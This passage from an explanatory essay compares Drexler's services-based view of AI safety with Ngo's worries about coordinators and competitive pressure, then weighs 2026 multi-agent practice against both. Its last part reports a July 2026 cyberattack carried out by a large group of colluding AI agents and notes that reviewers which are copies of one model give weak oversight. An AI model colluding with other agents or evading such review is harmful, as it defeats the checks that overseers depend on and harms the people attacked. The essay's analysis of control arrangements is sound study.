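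A leader can also keep the right to decide without really using it. Ngo imagined a chief executive who could no longer improve on an AI system's advice. The company would have little reason to keep the executive and might give the system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and thought it more relevant than the other threats. They disagreed less about the danger than about how strongly competition would push companies toward it.

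Ngo also argued that safety researchers should still concentrate on unified agents, because these agents are more likely to cause a catastrophe. Cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk by nine tenths removes only 4.5. But these reductions are so close that the choice could well depend on which risk is easier to reduce.

### Safety without trust

Since June 2024, Drexler has published essays on these questions in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*. "AI Safety Without Trusting AI", from January 2025, argues that people don't have to trust entities smarter than themselves. In 1986 he wanted at least some trustworthy AI systems to help people deal with the rest. He now aims to get reliable results even when nobody trusts the individual systems. The 2019 report had already suggested that trustworthiness could emerge from how people arranged them.

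This would remove the need to find a trustworthy machine, but people would still have to trust the arrangement, including whoever divided the work and decided what each system could see.

"Orchestrating Intelligence", from June 2025, offers a possible answer to Ngo's worry about the coordinator. Drexler expects AI to become so specialised that being a generalist is itself a specialised role. A coordinator might therefore be good at assigning work without being the best at doing it. But a human manager can be dangerous without knowing how to do the staff's jobs, so people would still have to limit what the coordinator could order.

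His advice to governments has also changed. In 1986 he wanted the democracies to stay ahead while offering the Soviets a part in the work. In May 2025 he published "Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race", which says the uncertainties are too great and favours security through cooperation. Another essay from that month suggests using strategic pressure to overcome obstacles to mutually beneficial agreements.

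Drexler thinks cooperation will become more attractive because AI could greatly increase available resources. If total wealth grew a hundredfold, a country that accepted half its former share would still be fifty times richer. In the 2018 talk, he imagined billionaires competing to build starships while poor families in rural Africa could afford to travel into orbit. The argument is much stronger for wealth than for military power, because a country fifty times richer may still fear a rival that could destroy it.

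### Agents and services in 2026

By 2026, AI companies were selling general agents that could work on one assignment for hours. The same model can write a program, look up information and draft a report, so these agents are less specialised than Drexler's services were meant to be. Ngo and Branwen were more accurate on this point. But developers also divide large jobs among many agents, some of which plan the work while others do or review it. The group of agents on Anthropic's main internal platform looks more like Drexler's picture of automated research than like one mind rewriting itself.

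However, the planning and reviewing agents may be copies of the same model, which would make the review much less independent than it looks. The July 2026 cyberattack by a large group of OpenAI agents also casts doubt on the 2019 report's claim that people can "readily" prevent AI systems from colluding. Drexler made that claim about systems that only answer questions, so the attack doesn't directly refute it. But companies now run huge numbers of agents that can act, and those evidently need much stronger limits.

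The evidence on human control is mixed. By Anthropic's index, none of the company's AI research was fully autonomous, which fits Drexler's expectation that people would keep directing the work. But the share that Claude led rose steeply within six months, as one would expect from Ngo's argument about efficiency. If that share keeps rising, AI companies may be among the first to face the situation of Ngo's chief executive.
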